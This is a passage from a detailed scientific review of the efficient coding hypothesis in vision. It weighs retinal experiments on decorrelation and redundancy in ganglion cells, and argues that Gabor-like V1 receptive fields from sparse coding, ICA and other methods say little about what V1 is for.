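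Atick and Redlich compared the theory with people's ability to see faint stripes. The theory predicts that contrast sensitivity hardly depends on the light level for coarse stripes but grows with the square root of the light for fine ones. Human measurements from 1967, taken at light levels tenfold apart, followed the predicted curves fairly well. Atick and Redlich had to set several constants, but they used the same values at every light level. The theory describes the combined output of all the ganglion cells, so Atick did not expect it to match recordings from single cells as closely. As the light dims, the size of detail that people see best grows more than the size that single cells respond to best, and the theory's predictions are closer to the human results.

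The same calculation applies to colour. The sensitivities of L and M cones overlap so much that their signals are highly correlated, as in the two-pixel example. Their sum has a high signal-to-noise ratio and can preserve fine detail. Their difference, which conveys colour, is noisier, so the best filter blurs it more.

### Many codes are equally good

The theory determines the gain at each frequency but not the shapes of the receptive fields. In the two-pixel example, the whitened sum and difference convey exactly as much information as the two centre-surround outputs, and so do infinitely many other mixtures. Atick and Redlich obtained a single answer because they also assumed that all cells have the same receptive field in different positions, and that each cell takes input from nearby receptors.

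Doi and Lewicki examined this freedom with a model in which a limited number of noisy neurons encode a blurred, noisy image. They looked for codes that allow the most accurate reconstruction of the original. One of the best codes, chosen at random, had receptive fields with no clear structure. They then added further criteria for choosing among the best codes, without making the reconstruction worse. Favouring receptive fields with few strong connections did not produce a centre-surround form. Favouring codes in which few neurons respond at once gave Gabor-like fields, similar to those in V1. Only spatial locality, which requires each neuron to draw on a compact patch of the image, produced the centre-surround form.

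So the centre-surround form fits efficient coding combined with a preference for short connections, which would save space in a crowded retina. It is not evidence for efficient coding alone.

The model also shows how much noise matters. When the noise in the image was as strong as the signal and there was one neuron per cone, reconstructing the image from a fully whitened code gave an error of 82 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for the best code. With 16 cones per neuron, the errors were 43 and 38 per cent. Whitening comes closer to the best code there because, with so few neurons, a code can convey only the coarse patterns, which contain less noise.

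The best code depends on the objective, even when the image has no noise. Full whitening maximises information, but whitening only halfway minimises the reconstruction error.

Doi and Lewicki derived a testable prediction from their model. From their brightest condition to their dimmest, the number of cones in a receptive field's centre should grow by 780 per cent at the centre of gaze but by only 25 per cent in the periphery. They knew of no direct test in monkeys, but recordings from the retinas of cats and rabbits, which have many cones per ganglion cell as the monkey's periphery does, had shown only small changes.

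### Barlow's revision

Forty years after the original proposal, Barlow concluded that it had been right to stress the importance of redundancy but wrong to stress compression. One reason was that the two optic nerves together contain about 2 million fibres, while V1 alone has around a billion neurons. Those neurons can't create information about the scene, so if their total capacity is larger than the optic nerves', redundancy must increase. Barlow had once hoped to avoid this conclusion by supposing that most cortical neurons hardly ever fire, but he found no convincing evidence for this.

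Compression would also make learning harder. To discover that a sound predicts food, an animal needs to know how often the sound occurs, with or without food. In a compressed code, each neuron is active for many different events, so no single neuron's activity shows how often one event occurs. Ten on-off neurons can give each of 1,000 events its own pattern, but in a simple model that Barlow developed with Tony Gardner-Medwin, reliably counting how often each event occurs requires about 1,000 neurons.

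Barlow therefore proposed that the brain should make redundancy explicit instead of removing it. Regularities in the input are useful because they let an animal predict what will happen next. A code with many neurons, few of them active at once, could represent common events and their frequencies in a form that other neurons can easily use. Barlow still thought reducing redundancy was right when the only task is to send information from one place to another.

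## Does the retina code natural scenes as the theory predicts?

Everything a mammal sees passes through its optic nerves, so the theory of efficient coding is most likely to hold in the retina. To test it, researchers usually take a retina out of the eye, project images onto it and record from many ganglion cells at once. In primates they concentrate on the four most numerous types, which are the ON and OFF forms of midget and parasol cells. Midget cells have smaller receptive fields than parasol cells. ON cells fire when the centre of their receptive field gets brighter, and OFF cells fire when it gets darker. The receptive fields of each type tile the whole view in a pattern called a mosaic.

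### Why there are ON and OFF cells

A single cell that signalled both brightening and darkening would have to fire constantly at a moderate rate, so that it could slow down as well as speed up. With two cells, an ON cell can signal brightening and an OFF cell can signal darkening, and both can stay fairly quiet when little changes. If pairing saves spikes, we also need to explain why the brain doesn't use opposite pairs for everything.

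Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, answer this with a model in which neurons encode a quantity I. The rest of the brain must be able to recover I by adding up the neurons' firing rates with suitable weights. The cost of a code is the average squared firing rate plus a charge for large weights. If I varies widely and is seldom zero, an ON and OFF pair is cheapest. If I is never negative and often exactly zero, an OFF cell would have to fire through all the zeros, so ON cells alone are cheaper. They win when

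share of moments with I = 0 > (average of I)² / (average of I²)

Suppose I is zero some of the time and otherwise takes all values between 0 and 1 equally often. ON cells alone are the better choice when I is zero more than three-sevenths (about 43 per cent) of the time.

Dorrell and colleagues conclude that the retina should split its signals into ON and OFF channels because they are rarely zero, and that sparse codes in the cortex should not be split. Physiologists knew about ON and OFF cells long before this theory existed, so the split is weak support for it. The theory's new prediction is how sparse a signal must be before splitting stops being optimal, which Dorrell and colleagues checked in simulations.

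### Mosaics and cell types

The theory also predicts how the ON and OFF mosaics should line up. *Scene statistics and noise determine the relative arrangement of receptive field mosaics* (Jun et al., 2021) found that the best arrangement switches abruptly as noise increases. When noise is low, each ON field should lie on top of an OFF field. The same spot can't be brighter and darker than average at once, so the two cells rarely fire together and carry little redundant information. When noise is high, cells do better with higher thresholds. Neighbours then seldom fire together anyway, and placing ON fields in the gaps between OFF fields becomes more useful. The switch also occurred with artificial images, so it does not depend on the fine details of natural scenes.

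According to Virgili and Marre, Roy and colleagues found in 2021 that ON and OFF receptive fields in real retinas lie farther apart than they would by chance. The theory predicts this arrangement when noise is high. An animal can't rearrange these fields between noon and dusk, so the arrangement may reflect the needs of dim light. But whether it matches the theory depends on how noisy the retina is.

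Efficient coding can also explain why there are both midget and parasol cells. Theorists gave a model retina two cell types and a fixed number of spikes, then optimised how it encoded natural movies. One type became numerous, with small fields and slow responses, like midget cells, while the other became sparser, with large fields and fast responses, like parasol cells. The model also reproduced the way midget cells become less dominant away from the centre of gaze. *Efficient coding by midget and parasol ganglion cells in the human retina* (2020) reports that in human retinas the two types divide natural movies into adjacent bands of spatial and temporal frequency that contain equal power.

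### From the ground to the sky

In a mouse's view, the light signal is weak near the ground and much stronger in the sky, with a sharp change at the horizon. If noise is the same everywhere, cells that look at the sky receive a cleaner signal than cells that look at the ground. Gupta, Młynarski and colleagues (2023), in *Panoramic visual statistics shape retina-wide organization of receptive fields*, worked out what this should do to receptive fields. They optimised model fields on 50,000 small patches of photographs from the mouse's environment, and made three predictions:

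- surrounds should become stronger, relative to the centre, from the ground to the sky
- centres should become smaller in the same direction
- cells that look at the horizon should have lopsided surrounds, stronger in the upper half.

Gupta and colleagues measured 31,135 fields in 11 mouse retinas and found all three trends, although researchers had generally thought that each type of ganglion cell has much the same field all over the retina. The trends ran vertically but not horizontally across the view, and appeared in all ten groups into which the team sorted the cells. The lopsided fields formed a streak across the retina, centred on the horizon. Recordings from the ends of ganglion cell axons in the brains of three awake mice showed the same trends in about 10,000 fields, although the lopsidedness covered more of the view.

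This is the theory's most impressive success because the predictions were surprising and specific, though they concern only directions of change. The model also penalises connections to distant points of the image. Without that penalty, its best receptive fields are Gabor-like, so here too the centre-surround shape depends on assuming that short connections are favoured.

### How much information gets through?

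A retina could follow every predicted trend and still send far less information than it might. Doi, Gauthier and colleagues (2012), in *Efficient Coding of Spatial Information in the Primate Retina*, therefore calculated a score. They recorded from midget and parasol cells in patches of macaque retina, using patterns fine enough to show how strongly each cone influences each ganglion cell. The largest patch contained 706 cones and 131 ganglion cells. They put the measured connections into a simple model:

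r = W(s + n₁) + n₂

Here, s lists the cones' signals when the eye views a natural image, W lists the connection strengths, and r lists the ganglion cells' responses. The noise n₁ arises in the cones and n₂ later. Doi and colleagues calculated which W would convey the most information with the same number of cells, total response variance and total squared connection strength as the real retina. The real connections conveyed 80 per cent as much information as the best ones.

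Redundancy between cells of the same type was about 30 per cent in both the real retina and the best design. In this model, full whitening is never optimal, because the cones are noisy and strong connections use up resources. So redundancy alone does not show that a retina is inefficient.

The macaque retina is therefore fairly close to optimal at conveying still images under these constraints. But the calculation treats the cells as linear and assumes that noise in the cones is as strong as the signal. Measurements have not settled the true noise level, though making the noise ten times stronger or weaker changed the results only slightly. Both scores also come from the model, so they measure how efficient the wiring is but not how efficiently the cells use their spikes.

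### Thresholds and correlation

Recordings from salamander retinas suggest that centre-surround fields contribute less to removing correlations than the classical theory assumes. Researchers at Harvard showed the retinas a flickering pattern with the same correlations in space and time as natural scenes. For cells 300 micrometres apart, the retina removed 92 per cent of the correlation. The surrounds accounted for about a quarter of this reduction and random variation in the spikes for about 15 per cent. The remaining 60 per cent came from nonlinear processing, especially high thresholds.

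A cell with a high threshold stays silent until its input is strong, then fires a short burst. Two such cells can burst at different moments even when their inputs are similar. High thresholds also use spikes efficiently, because spike counts vary randomly and it is easier to distinguish a burst from silence than to tell two moderate firing rates apart. For a salamander cell that averages 1.1 spikes a second, the best code is to stay silent 94.5 per cent of the time and fire at 20 spikes a second the rest of the time. The median salamander cell conveyed 73 per cent of the maximum possible information at its average firing rate. An estimate from published macaque recordings gave 81 per cent.

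When the Harvard group modelled several neurons with very similar inputs, raising the neurons' thresholds made their spikes less correlated but more redundant. It still increased the total information they conveyed, up to a point. Measuring correlation alone is therefore not enough to tell how efficient a code is.

In *Inferring hidden structure in multilayered neural circuits* (2018), Maheswaranathan, Kastner and colleagues looked inside the salamander retina for the source of the decorrelation. They fitted a two-stage model to the spikes of 23 ganglion cells. The first stage closely resembled bipolar cells, which relay signals from photoreceptors to ganglion cells. In the model, most of the spatial decorrelation occurred where bipolar cells pass on their signals, because the thresholds there blocked all but the strongest inputs.

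Mammalian retinas also limit correlation without removing it. In *Transformation of Stimulus Correlations by the Retina* (2013), Simmons, Prentice and colleagues compared guinea pig retinas' responses to natural movies with their responses to white noise, a random flicker in which neighbouring points are unrelated. Correlations between cells were about 50 per cent higher for the movies, a much smaller rise than a model with fixed receptive fields predicted. But the model was about right for images with correlations in space and not in time. The retina seems to adjust more to correlations in time than to the correlations in space that the classical theory stresses.

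These experiments all used isolated retinas, where many ganglion cells are silent most of the time. *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* (2023) reports that ganglion cells in awake mice generally have high baseline activity. If this holds in other species, the efficiency scores of 73 and 81 per cent may overstate how efficient the retina is in a living animal.

### What happens when the eyes move

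Most tests of decorrelation used still pictures or artificial patterns, but animals shift their gaze several times a second, and each shift changes the image across the whole retina. Karamanlis, Khani and colleagues (2024), in *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes*, therefore moved photographs across marmoset retinas along paths that marmosets' eyes had followed while viewing natural scenes. The paths included the large jumps between fixations and the small movements during them.

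The four main types of ganglion cell differed widely in how much of the scene's correlation they removed. OFF midget cells removed most of it, and neighbours often fired during different fixations. ON parasol cells removed almost none, so their firing was nearly as correlated as the brightness of the corresponding points in the video. OFF parasol and ON midget cells were in between. ON and OFF parasol cells tended to fire together, although ON cells respond to brightening and OFF cells to darkening.

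Karamanlis and colleagues also measured how much information pairs of cells share. If two cells each convey 10 bits a second but together convey 18, then 2 bits are redundant, or 20 per cent of one cell's information. Redundancy between neighbouring parasol cells could exceed 20 per cent. OFF midget pairs had much less and often none. With white noise, all four cell types had little redundancy, so the high redundancy in parasol cells depended on natural scenes.

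Noise, which can make redundancy useful, is a poor explanation for it here. The light was bright enough for each cone to register about 3,000 photons a second, or 300 in a tenth of a second, and a count of 300 has a random scatter of only about 6 per cent. The cells' responses were also reliable. Across repeats of the same video, the variance of a cell's spike count was generally smaller than its mean, whereas the two are equal for spikes that occur at random.

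If neurons share information to protect it from noise, the least reliable cell types should share the most. But ON parasol cells were both the most reliable and the most correlated of the four types. In mice, too, the most correlated of four types of large ganglion cell responded much more reliably than the least correlated. Noise shared by neighbouring cells was too small to matter.

The correlation comes from how ganglion cells combine their inputs. Suppose a cell pools two small patches of an image, one 1 unit brighter than average and the other 1 unit darker. A linear cell adds +1 and −1 and does not respond. In a real parasol cell, each patch first goes through a bipolar cell that passes on little or nothing when its input is negative. An ON cell receives 1 from the bright patch, and an OFF cell in the same place receives 1 from the dark patch. Many ON and OFF cells therefore fire together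 when the gaze lands on a textured area such as foliage. The surrounds do not suppress this shared response effectively.

To check this explanation, Karamanlis and colleagues compared fixations with similar brightness but different amounts of fine detail. ON parasol cells responded more strongly, and their responses were more correlated, when there was more detail. A model with linear receptive fields could not reproduce this difference. A model that divided each receptive field into small nonlinear units predicted parasol cells' responses better. Most of the parasol cells' correlation came from the fixations where the two models' predictions differed most.

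Nonlinear processing increases correlation here, whereas it reduced correlation in the salamander experiments. The stimulus probably explains much of the difference. The flicker shown to the salamander retinas had the average correlations of natural scenes but lacked their edges and textures. It also lacked gaze shifts, which bring a new texture to many cells at once.

The theory could still hold if parasol cells, though redundant among themselves, help the brain correct noise in midget cells. The whole population would then be more efficient than any one cell type suggests. Karamanlis and colleagues consider this possible, but point out that midget and parasol signals travel at different speeds and along different pathways in the brain, which would make them hard to combine.

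### Stronger surrounds that barely whiten

A second marmoset study tested the classical mechanism directly. In *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli*, Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) estimated the receptive fields of 172 cells separately from their responses to white noise and to a natural movie. White noise has no correlations to remove, so efficient coding predicts stronger surrounds during the movie. They were stronger in all four groups of cells. OFF midget cells also had larger centres during the movie, as the theory predicts for scenes whose fine detail is weak relative to noise.

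The team then calculated how much these fields would whiten the movie. Artificial filters of the same size, designed to whiten it, flattened its power spectrum by 88 per cent at the frequency where the effect was greatest. The fields of ON parasol cells flattened it by only 10 to 13 per cent. The effect was negligible for OFF midget cells, OFF parasol cells and a mixed group of large OFF cells. Strong surrounds are therefore poor evidence of whitening unless someone calculates their effect.

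| Cell type | Removal of correlation from spikes, measured by Karamanlis and colleagues | Whitening by the receptive field, calculated by Vystrčilová and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ON parasol | Almost none | 10 to 13% |
| OFF parasol | Intermediate | Negligible |
| ON midget | Intermediate | Not studied |
| OFF midget | Strong | Negligible |

The cells whose receptive fields whiten the most have the most correlated spikes, and OFF midget cells decorrelate strongly even though their fields hardly whiten. The second column describes only the linear part of each cell's response. Vystrčilová and colleagues note that the retina might still whiten its output through thresholds or small eye movements, so their result is evidence against the surround as the mechanism, but not against the wider theory. For ON parasol cells, though, the recordings with natural gaze shifts show that these other mechanisms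 don't decorrelate the spikes either.

### Does the retina serve particular tasks?

The number of cell types is another difficulty for the theory. Virgili and Marre cite counts of at least 32 types of ganglion cell in the mouse and 23 to 32 in the macaque. Efficient coding can explain the split between ON and OFF cells, the division into fast and slow types and some further specialisation, but not the full variety. This may be partly because most theories use nearly linear cells. Types that respond differently to natural scenes can look alike in such a model, which then gives no reason for them to be separate.

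An older idea is that the retina has many types of ganglion cell because each extracts features useful for different behaviours. In 1959 Lettvin and colleagues described four types in the frog, including one that responds best to small dark spots, like the bugs frogs try to catch. On this view, it may be right for the retina to discard information that would help to reconstruct the image.

However, cell types and behaviours do not match one to one. In mice, at least two types contribute to the escape from a looming shadow, and one of them, the transient OFF alpha cell, also responds when the same image returns after an eye movement. Virgili and Marre therefore propose that each task draws on several types and that each type can serve several tasks. Efficient coding would describe a cell that serves very many tasks well, because such a cell would benefit from conveying as much information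 as possible, but a cell that serves only a few might have quite different properties.

This reply explains the rarer cell types well, but it fits the evidence on parasol cells less well. Virgili and Marre suggest that efficient coding may apply to general-purpose cells, such as parasol and midget cells. But ON parasol cells are the ones that depart from it most clearly when the gaze moves.

Karamanlis and colleagues suggest that the correlation itself may be useful. A single parasol cell might fire because its part of the scene has become brighter or because it contains an edge, and the brain can't tell which from that cell alone. If many ON and OFF cells fire together, an edge or texture is more likely to be the cause. Mammalian ganglion cells that detect the direction of motion give this idea some support, because they are clear examples of feature detectors and their responses can be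 more correlated than the stimulus.

What counts as noise also depends on the task. Passing shadows, for example, are noise to a fly judging its own motion. A retina might therefore need a code suited to noisy signals even in bright light. There is some evidence that retinal circuits deal with such noise. The circuit that detects motion needs certain inhibitory connections when a bar moves across a flickering background, but not when the background is plain.

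So the redundancy of parasol cells might be optimal for some task, but neither group has named the task and calculated how much redundancy it requires. Until someone does, the task-based account is a reasonable hypothesis about these cells, but its supporters could easily protect it from refutation by choosing a suitable task after seeing the responses. Researchers can now narrow the choice by silencing some ganglion cell types in mice and seeing which behaviours suffer. When they disturbed transient OFF alpha cells, the mice's response to looming shadows changed.

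## What do Gabor-like receptive fields show about the visual cortex?

Retinal ganglion cells mostly have round receptive fields, but many V1 neurons respond best to a bar or edge at a particular angle. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who discovered these neurons in cats in the late 1950s, called the ones whose fields have separate excitatory and inhibitory strips "simple cells". In the 1990s, researchers found that a program that learns to describe photographs using few active units develops very similar fields. *Sparse models for Computer Vision* (2017) calls this finding a breakthrough in the modelling of V1, and it is probably the best-known evidence for efficient coding in the cortex.

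### The Gabor function

Neuroscientists usually describe a simple cell's field with a Gabor function, a wave under a bell-shaped envelope. Loxley (2013), in *The two-dimensional Gabor function adapted to natural image statistics*, uses a form equivalent to

G = A exp[−½(x′²/σ₁² + y′²/σ₂²)] cos(ky′ + φ)

Here x′ and y′ are a point's position relative to the centre of the field, measured along the stripes of the wave (x′) and across them (y′). The field has these adjustable features:

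- the position of its centre, which determines where in the view the cell responds
- the angle of the stripes, which is the cell's preferred orientation
- σ₁ and σ₂, the length and width of the envelope
- k, which sets the spacing of the stripes (one full cycle is 2π/k wide)
- φ, the phase, which shifts the stripes within the envelope
- A, the overall strength.

With a phase of zero, the field has an excitatory strip in the middle and inhibitory strips on both sides, so the cell responds to a bright bar. With a phase of 90 degrees, one side is excitatory and the other inhibitory, so the cell responds to an edge.

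The envelope's shape determines how selective the cell is. Suppose the envelope is round (σ₁ = σ₂) and the wavelength is about three times σ₂. If we tilt a striped pattern 30 degrees from the preferred angle, a linear cell's response falls to 59 per cent of its maximum. With an envelope twice as long, the same tilt reduces the response to 13 per cent. The longer field is more selective for orientation but gives less precise information about position.

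A Gabor function is a convenient description of a simple cell, but its mathematical elegance is not evidence that the cell is optimal. A very small receptive field gives a precise position but covers too few stripes to be selective for their spacing, and theorists once thought the Gabor function was the best possible compromise between the two kinds of precision. Lindeberg (2017), in *Normative theory of visual receptive fields*, cites Stork and Wilson's objection that only a version of the function that uses complex numbers achieves this optimum, and that no single receptive field can have that form. Stork and Wilson also found that other functions often fit the data better.

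### Learning filters from photographs

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, started from the idea that any one image contains only a few of the many features found in images generally. They described a small patch of an image, I, as a sum of filters Fᵢ, each multiplied by an activity aᵢ. Their program then minimised the cost

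E = Σ(I − ΣaᵢFᵢ)² + λΣS(aᵢ)

The first term is the squared error in the filters' reconstruction of the patch, summed over its pixels. The second term, weighted by λ, penalizes spreading activity over many filters. Suppose S(a) is the absolute value of a. Two filters with activities of 3 and 4 have the same sum of squared activities, 25, as a single filter with an activity of 5, but the penalty is 7 for the pair and 5 for the single filter.

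Learning alternates between two steps. For each patch, the program keeps the filters fixed and adjusts the activities until the cost is as low as possible. After every 100 patches, it changes the filters slightly:

change in Fᵢ ∝ average of aᵢ × (image − reconstruction)

Each filter thus moves towards whatever the reconstruction missed in the patches where that filter was active. The program could also lower the penalty by making the filters stronger and the activities weaker. Olshausen and Field prevented this by adjusting each filter's strength to keep the variance of its activity constant.

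Olshausen and Field trained 192 filters, which began as random patterns, on about 400,000 patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. Almost all the filters became localised and oriented, and covered a range of positions, angles and sizes.

The Gabor-like shape of the filters depends on the structure of natural images. When Olshausen and Field gave the program artificial images made of a few isolated pixels, it learned isolated pixels. When they gave it images made of a few striped patterns that filled the patch, it learned those patterns.

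The result also depends on the sparseness penalty. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds uncorrelated patterns that capture as much of the variation between images as possible. When Olshausen and Field applied it to natural images, the patterns spread over the whole patch, and most did not resemble any known cortical receptive field. They got the same patterns from random noise with the power spectrum of natural images, so ordinary PCA does not capture the structure that distinguishes edges from such noise.

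The penalty is equivalent to an assumption about how often each level of activity occurs. According to *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function* (2021), assuming that most activities are near zero and a few are large produces local, oriented fields, while assuming that activities follow a bell curve produces fields that spread more widely. Olshausen and Field found that three different penalties gave similar results, but according to *Sparse models for Computer Vision*, the exact assumption has a major effect on the filters and needs tuning.

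### Independent components

In 1997 Bell and Sejnowski obtained similar filters with independent component analysis, or ICA. This method makes the filters' outputs share as little information as possible, which is a stricter requirement than decorrelation.

For example, suppose a patch can contain two edges, which occur independently. Each is absent 80 per cent of the time and otherwise has a strength of +1 (light on the left) or −1 (light on the right), with equal probability. One neuron responds to the sum of the two strengths and another to their difference. Their responses are uncorrelated, but both neurons respond equally strongly whenever exactly one edge is present, and their responses share about 0.9 bits of information. If each neuron responds to a different edge instead, their responses share no information, and each neuron is silent more often.

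After whitening an image, we can mix the outputs in infinitely many ways without making them correlated again, as in the earlier two-pixel example. ICA chooses the mixture whose outputs share the least information. For natural images, this gives local, oriented filters.

Bell and Sejnowski's result is not fully independent support for Olshausen and Field's. Loxley shows that the sparse coding learning rule becomes the ICA rule when there is no noise and there are no more filters than image dimensions.

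### How much do oriented filters gain?

If V1 has oriented fields to reduce redundancy, those fields should remove much more of it than other filters do. Earlier estimates of the gain from ICA ranged from less than 5 per cent to more than 100 per cent. To resolve the disagreement, Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2008), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, used the same colour photographs as the study with the largest estimate and divided them into patches of 7 by 7 pixels.

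The baseline was a set of filters that remove all correlation but are otherwise random. The table shows how much redundancy each method removed, in bits per number used to describe a patch.

| Filters | Colour images | Grey images |
|---|---|---|
| Random decorrelating filters | 4.07 | 3.13 |
| Centre-surround decorrelating filters | 4.13 | 3.15 |
| PCA | 4.13 | 3.16 |
| ICA (oriented) | 4.20 | 3.20 |

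ICA removed only slightly more redundancy than the random filters did. The difference was 3.2 per cent of the redundancy ICA removed for colour images and 2.4 per cent for grey ones. The gain was also about 3 per cent for larger patches. Eichhorn and colleagues could not find out how the earlier study had arrived at a gain of more than 100 per cent, but they calculated that its other figures implied a gain of less than 15 per cent.

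The oriented filters that ICA produces did worse than PCA's at reconstructing images, needing up to 1 bit more per output for the same error. Any real code has to round its outputs, which divides the space of possible images into cells. PCA's cells are rectangular because its filters are at right angles to each other. ICA's filters are not, so its cells are slanted, and an image can be further from the centre of its cell. In a two-dimensional example, slanted cells more than doubled the squared error at the same information rate.

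The third test measured how well each method's statistical model fits new patches. ICA's model has 10,440 adjustable parameters for colour images. Eichhorn and colleagues compared it with a model that has only two, which describe how overall contrast varies among whitened patches. The shape of the filters makes no difference to this model. Compared with random filters, ICA improved the fit by 0.16 bits per number in the patch for colour images and 0.09 for grey ones. The two-parameter model improved it by 0.28 for colour and 0.29 for grey.

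The simple model performs better because ICA's outputs aren't independent. In a high-contrast patch, many filters respond strongly at once. Real visual neurons seem to compensate for this with divisive normalisation, in which the activity of a group of neurons scales down the response of each. In preliminary work by the same group, normalisation and oriented filters together gave an improvement of about 10 per cent, and normalisation alone was only 2 per cent worse.

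These results apply to linear filters with or without normalisation. Eichhorn and colleagues did not fully test Olshausen and Field's original model, which also allows for noise and for more filters than pixels. No one knows how much redundancy remains in natural images after decorrelation. Chandler and Field estimated that more remains than decorrelation removes, but such estimates are very difficult to make. So although orienting the filters removes little redundancy, a quite different code might remove much more.

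V1-like filters are near-optimal at reducing redundancy among linear codes for small patches of natural images. But random decorrelating filters achieve about 97 per cent of that score, so the high score is little evidence about natural selection, as with Bialek's randomly placed light receptors.

### Comparing the filters with real cells

Olshausen and Field's learned filters differed somewhat from real simple cells. On average, the filters were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, while real receptive fields are about twice as long as wide. The filters responded to a range of stripe spacings 1.1 octaves wide, compared with about 1.5 octaves for real cells. (An octave is a factor of two.) Olshausen and Field considered these values reasonably similar, and noted that their model did not explain other properties of simple cells, such as their preference for one direction of motion.

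More detailed comparisons have been less favourable. *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis* reports that Dario Ringach found important differences between the receptive fields of macaque simple cells and the filters that ICA learns. Rehn and Sommer later reproduced the variety of real fields with a model that limits how many neurons can be active. This kind of sparseness improves the match, but theorists chose it after physiologists had measured the cells.

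Loxley instead assumed from the start that every filter is a Gabor function, and had a program learn the parameters of each function from photographs. Learning mainly changed the size, elongation and stripe spacing of the filters. Larger filters had wider stripes, as one would expect if natural images look similar at every scale. Learning the orientations and phases brought no benefit. Loxley could make the filters precise about either orientation or spacing by changing how fast the different parameters could adapt. The resulting filters matched some important properties of real cells, but the statistics of natural images did not determine a single best set.

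### More neurons than inputs

Compression in V1 would be surprising, because by Barlow's figures the area has about 500 neurons for every fibre in the optic nerves.

A code is overcomplete if it has more neurons than are needed to represent the input. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) examined whether V1 uses such a code. An overcomplete code may require fewer spikes, despite its extra neurons. In the earlier example of ten on-off neurons that represent 1,000 events, about five neurons are active at a time. With a separate neuron for each event, only one has to be active. Whether this reduces total energy use depends on how much energy it takes to build and maintain the extra neurons, which the sparseness penalty doesn't include.

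Shan and Cottrell (2013), in *Efficient Visual Coding*, model compression and expansion as separate stages. The first compresses patches of 256 pixels while limiting the number of connections, which produces centre-surround fields like those in the retina. The second expands the result to 512 outputs with sparse coding, which produces oriented fields like those in V1. Because the retina and V1 have different objectives in the model, evidence that the retina compresses its input efficiently is not evidence that V1 does.

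A sparse code should also show up in recordings from the cortex. *Think the brain is always efficient?* (Apte, 2021) describes a study of several cortical regions in primates by Anne Sereno and colleagues. Neurons whose activity looked sparse by the usual measures still had significantly correlated signals, and the researchers called this "pseudosparse" coding. The correlation may be useful, but it means that counting active neurons can't establish that they carry separate information, as sparse coding theory supposes they do.

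### Other routes to the same filters

Gabor-like filters can emerge without a sparseness penalty. Heidemann (2006) multiplied image patches by a bell-shaped window, so that they faded towards the edges, and then applied PCA. Groups of the resulting components can be combined into Gabor-like filters that resemble those of ICA, according to *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (Passi, Robinson and Bonner, 2026). This is mathematically plausible because natural images have similar statistics at every position, so their principal components are close to waves, and a wave under a bell-shaped window is a Gabor function. If we assume that receptive fields are local, correlations between pairs of points may be enough to explain the rest of their Gabor-like form.

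Lindeberg's theory starts from requirements for the first stage of a visual system, and uses no photographs or measure of efficiency. The responses should be linear, and blurring an image should never create new detail. If an object moves sideways, comes closer or turns slightly away, another receptive field should respond to the new view as the original field did to the old one. This last requirement is meant to let later stages recognise the object from any position.

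Lindeberg proves that the blurring must then follow a bell curve, g, which may be stretched in one direction. The receptive fields are this curve and its derivatives. Across a field of width σ, the first two derivatives are

−(y/σ²)g and (y²/σ⁴ − 1/σ²)g

The first is positive on one side and negative on the other, so it detects edges. The second has a negative strip between two positive ones, so it detects dark bars, or bright bars if its sign is reversed. Both look much like Gabor functions with few stripes, but unlike many Gabor functions, they give exactly zero response to uniform illumination.

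Lindeberg concludes that the receptive fields of the retina and V1 are "very close to ideal" under these requirements. The evidence is that the model fields look like a selection of published fields when the size of each model field is set to suit the cell. This comparison shows that V1 contains fields of the right general shape, but not that it contains the complete family the theory requires, and it doesn't measure how much worse an animal would see with different fields.

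Training on a task can also produce Gabor-like filters. In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained a neural network, now known as AlexNet, to sort 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 categories. Many of the 96 filters in its first layer became Gabor-like, while others responded to blobs of colour. The training rewarded only correct labels, but the design limited each first-layer filter to a patch of 11 by 11 pixels.

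| Method | What it optimises or requires | Where the small size of the fields comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding | Accurate reconstruction with few active filters | Learned, within small patches |
| ICA | Outputs that share little information | Learned, within small patches |
| PCA with a window | Capturing the most variation | Imposed by the window |
| Lindeberg's theory | Consistent responses when the view changes | Follows from the requirements |
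| Image classifier | Correct labels | Imposed by the size of the filters |

This convergence is good evidence that Gabor-like filters suit the structure of natural images. Objects have edges, and edges are local, have an orientation and vary in size, so such filters will be useful to many kinds of visual system. We should therefore expect V1 to have something like them.

Gabor-like receptive fields are poor evidence about what V1 is for. If a sparse coder, a classifier and a system built for consistency would all have them, finding them in V1 doesn't favour any of the three. The details of the fields might, but only if each theory makes a precise prediction before anyone sees the data. Even if we knew V1's objective, the resemblance wouldn't measure how well V1 achieves it. An argument about the limits of AI based on this convergence would also have to show that the filters are the best possible,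 not just suitable.

Eichhorn and colleagues think theorists should move on from reconstructing pixels, because the purpose of vision is to make successful predictions about things that matter to the animal. They propose testing whether oriented filters help recover the three-dimensional shape of objects.

### Can people see the textures that vary most?

Efficient coding makes more specific predictions about how well people can see different textures. Teşileanu, Conte and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient coding of natural scene statistics predicts discrimination thresholds for grayscale textures*, argue that these predictions depend on what limits performance. If input is plentiful and the capacity to transmit it is scarce, an efficient system reduces its gain for features that vary a lot, so people should be less sensitive to them. But the brain has to estimate a texture from a limited number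 of points, which makes the estimate noisy. An efficient system should then concentrate on the features that vary most between scenes, since small variations would be lost in the noise. This gives the opposite prediction:

threshold ∝ 1 / standard deviation of the feature in natural scenes

The threshold is the weakest version of a texture that people can reliably detect. If one feature varies twice as much as another between patches of scenery, people should be able to detect the more variable one at half the strength.

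An earlier study had supported this prediction for black-and-white textures, and Teşileanu and colleagues extended it to textures of black, grey and white squares. A two-by-two block of these squares can have 81 patterns, and it takes 66 numbers to describe how often they all occur in a texture. They measured these numbers in patches of natural photographs and found that relations between pairs of squares varied much more than relations among three or four.

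Six people then viewed a grid of 64 by 64 squares for 120 milliseconds. A strip along one of the four sides differed in texture from the rest, and they had to say which side it was on. As predicted, they were so insensitive to most textures based on three or four squares that the researchers could not reliably measure a threshold. For textures based on pairs, the researchers measured 311 thresholds. After they multiplied all the predictions by one constant, half of the predictions were within 13 per cent of the measured value.

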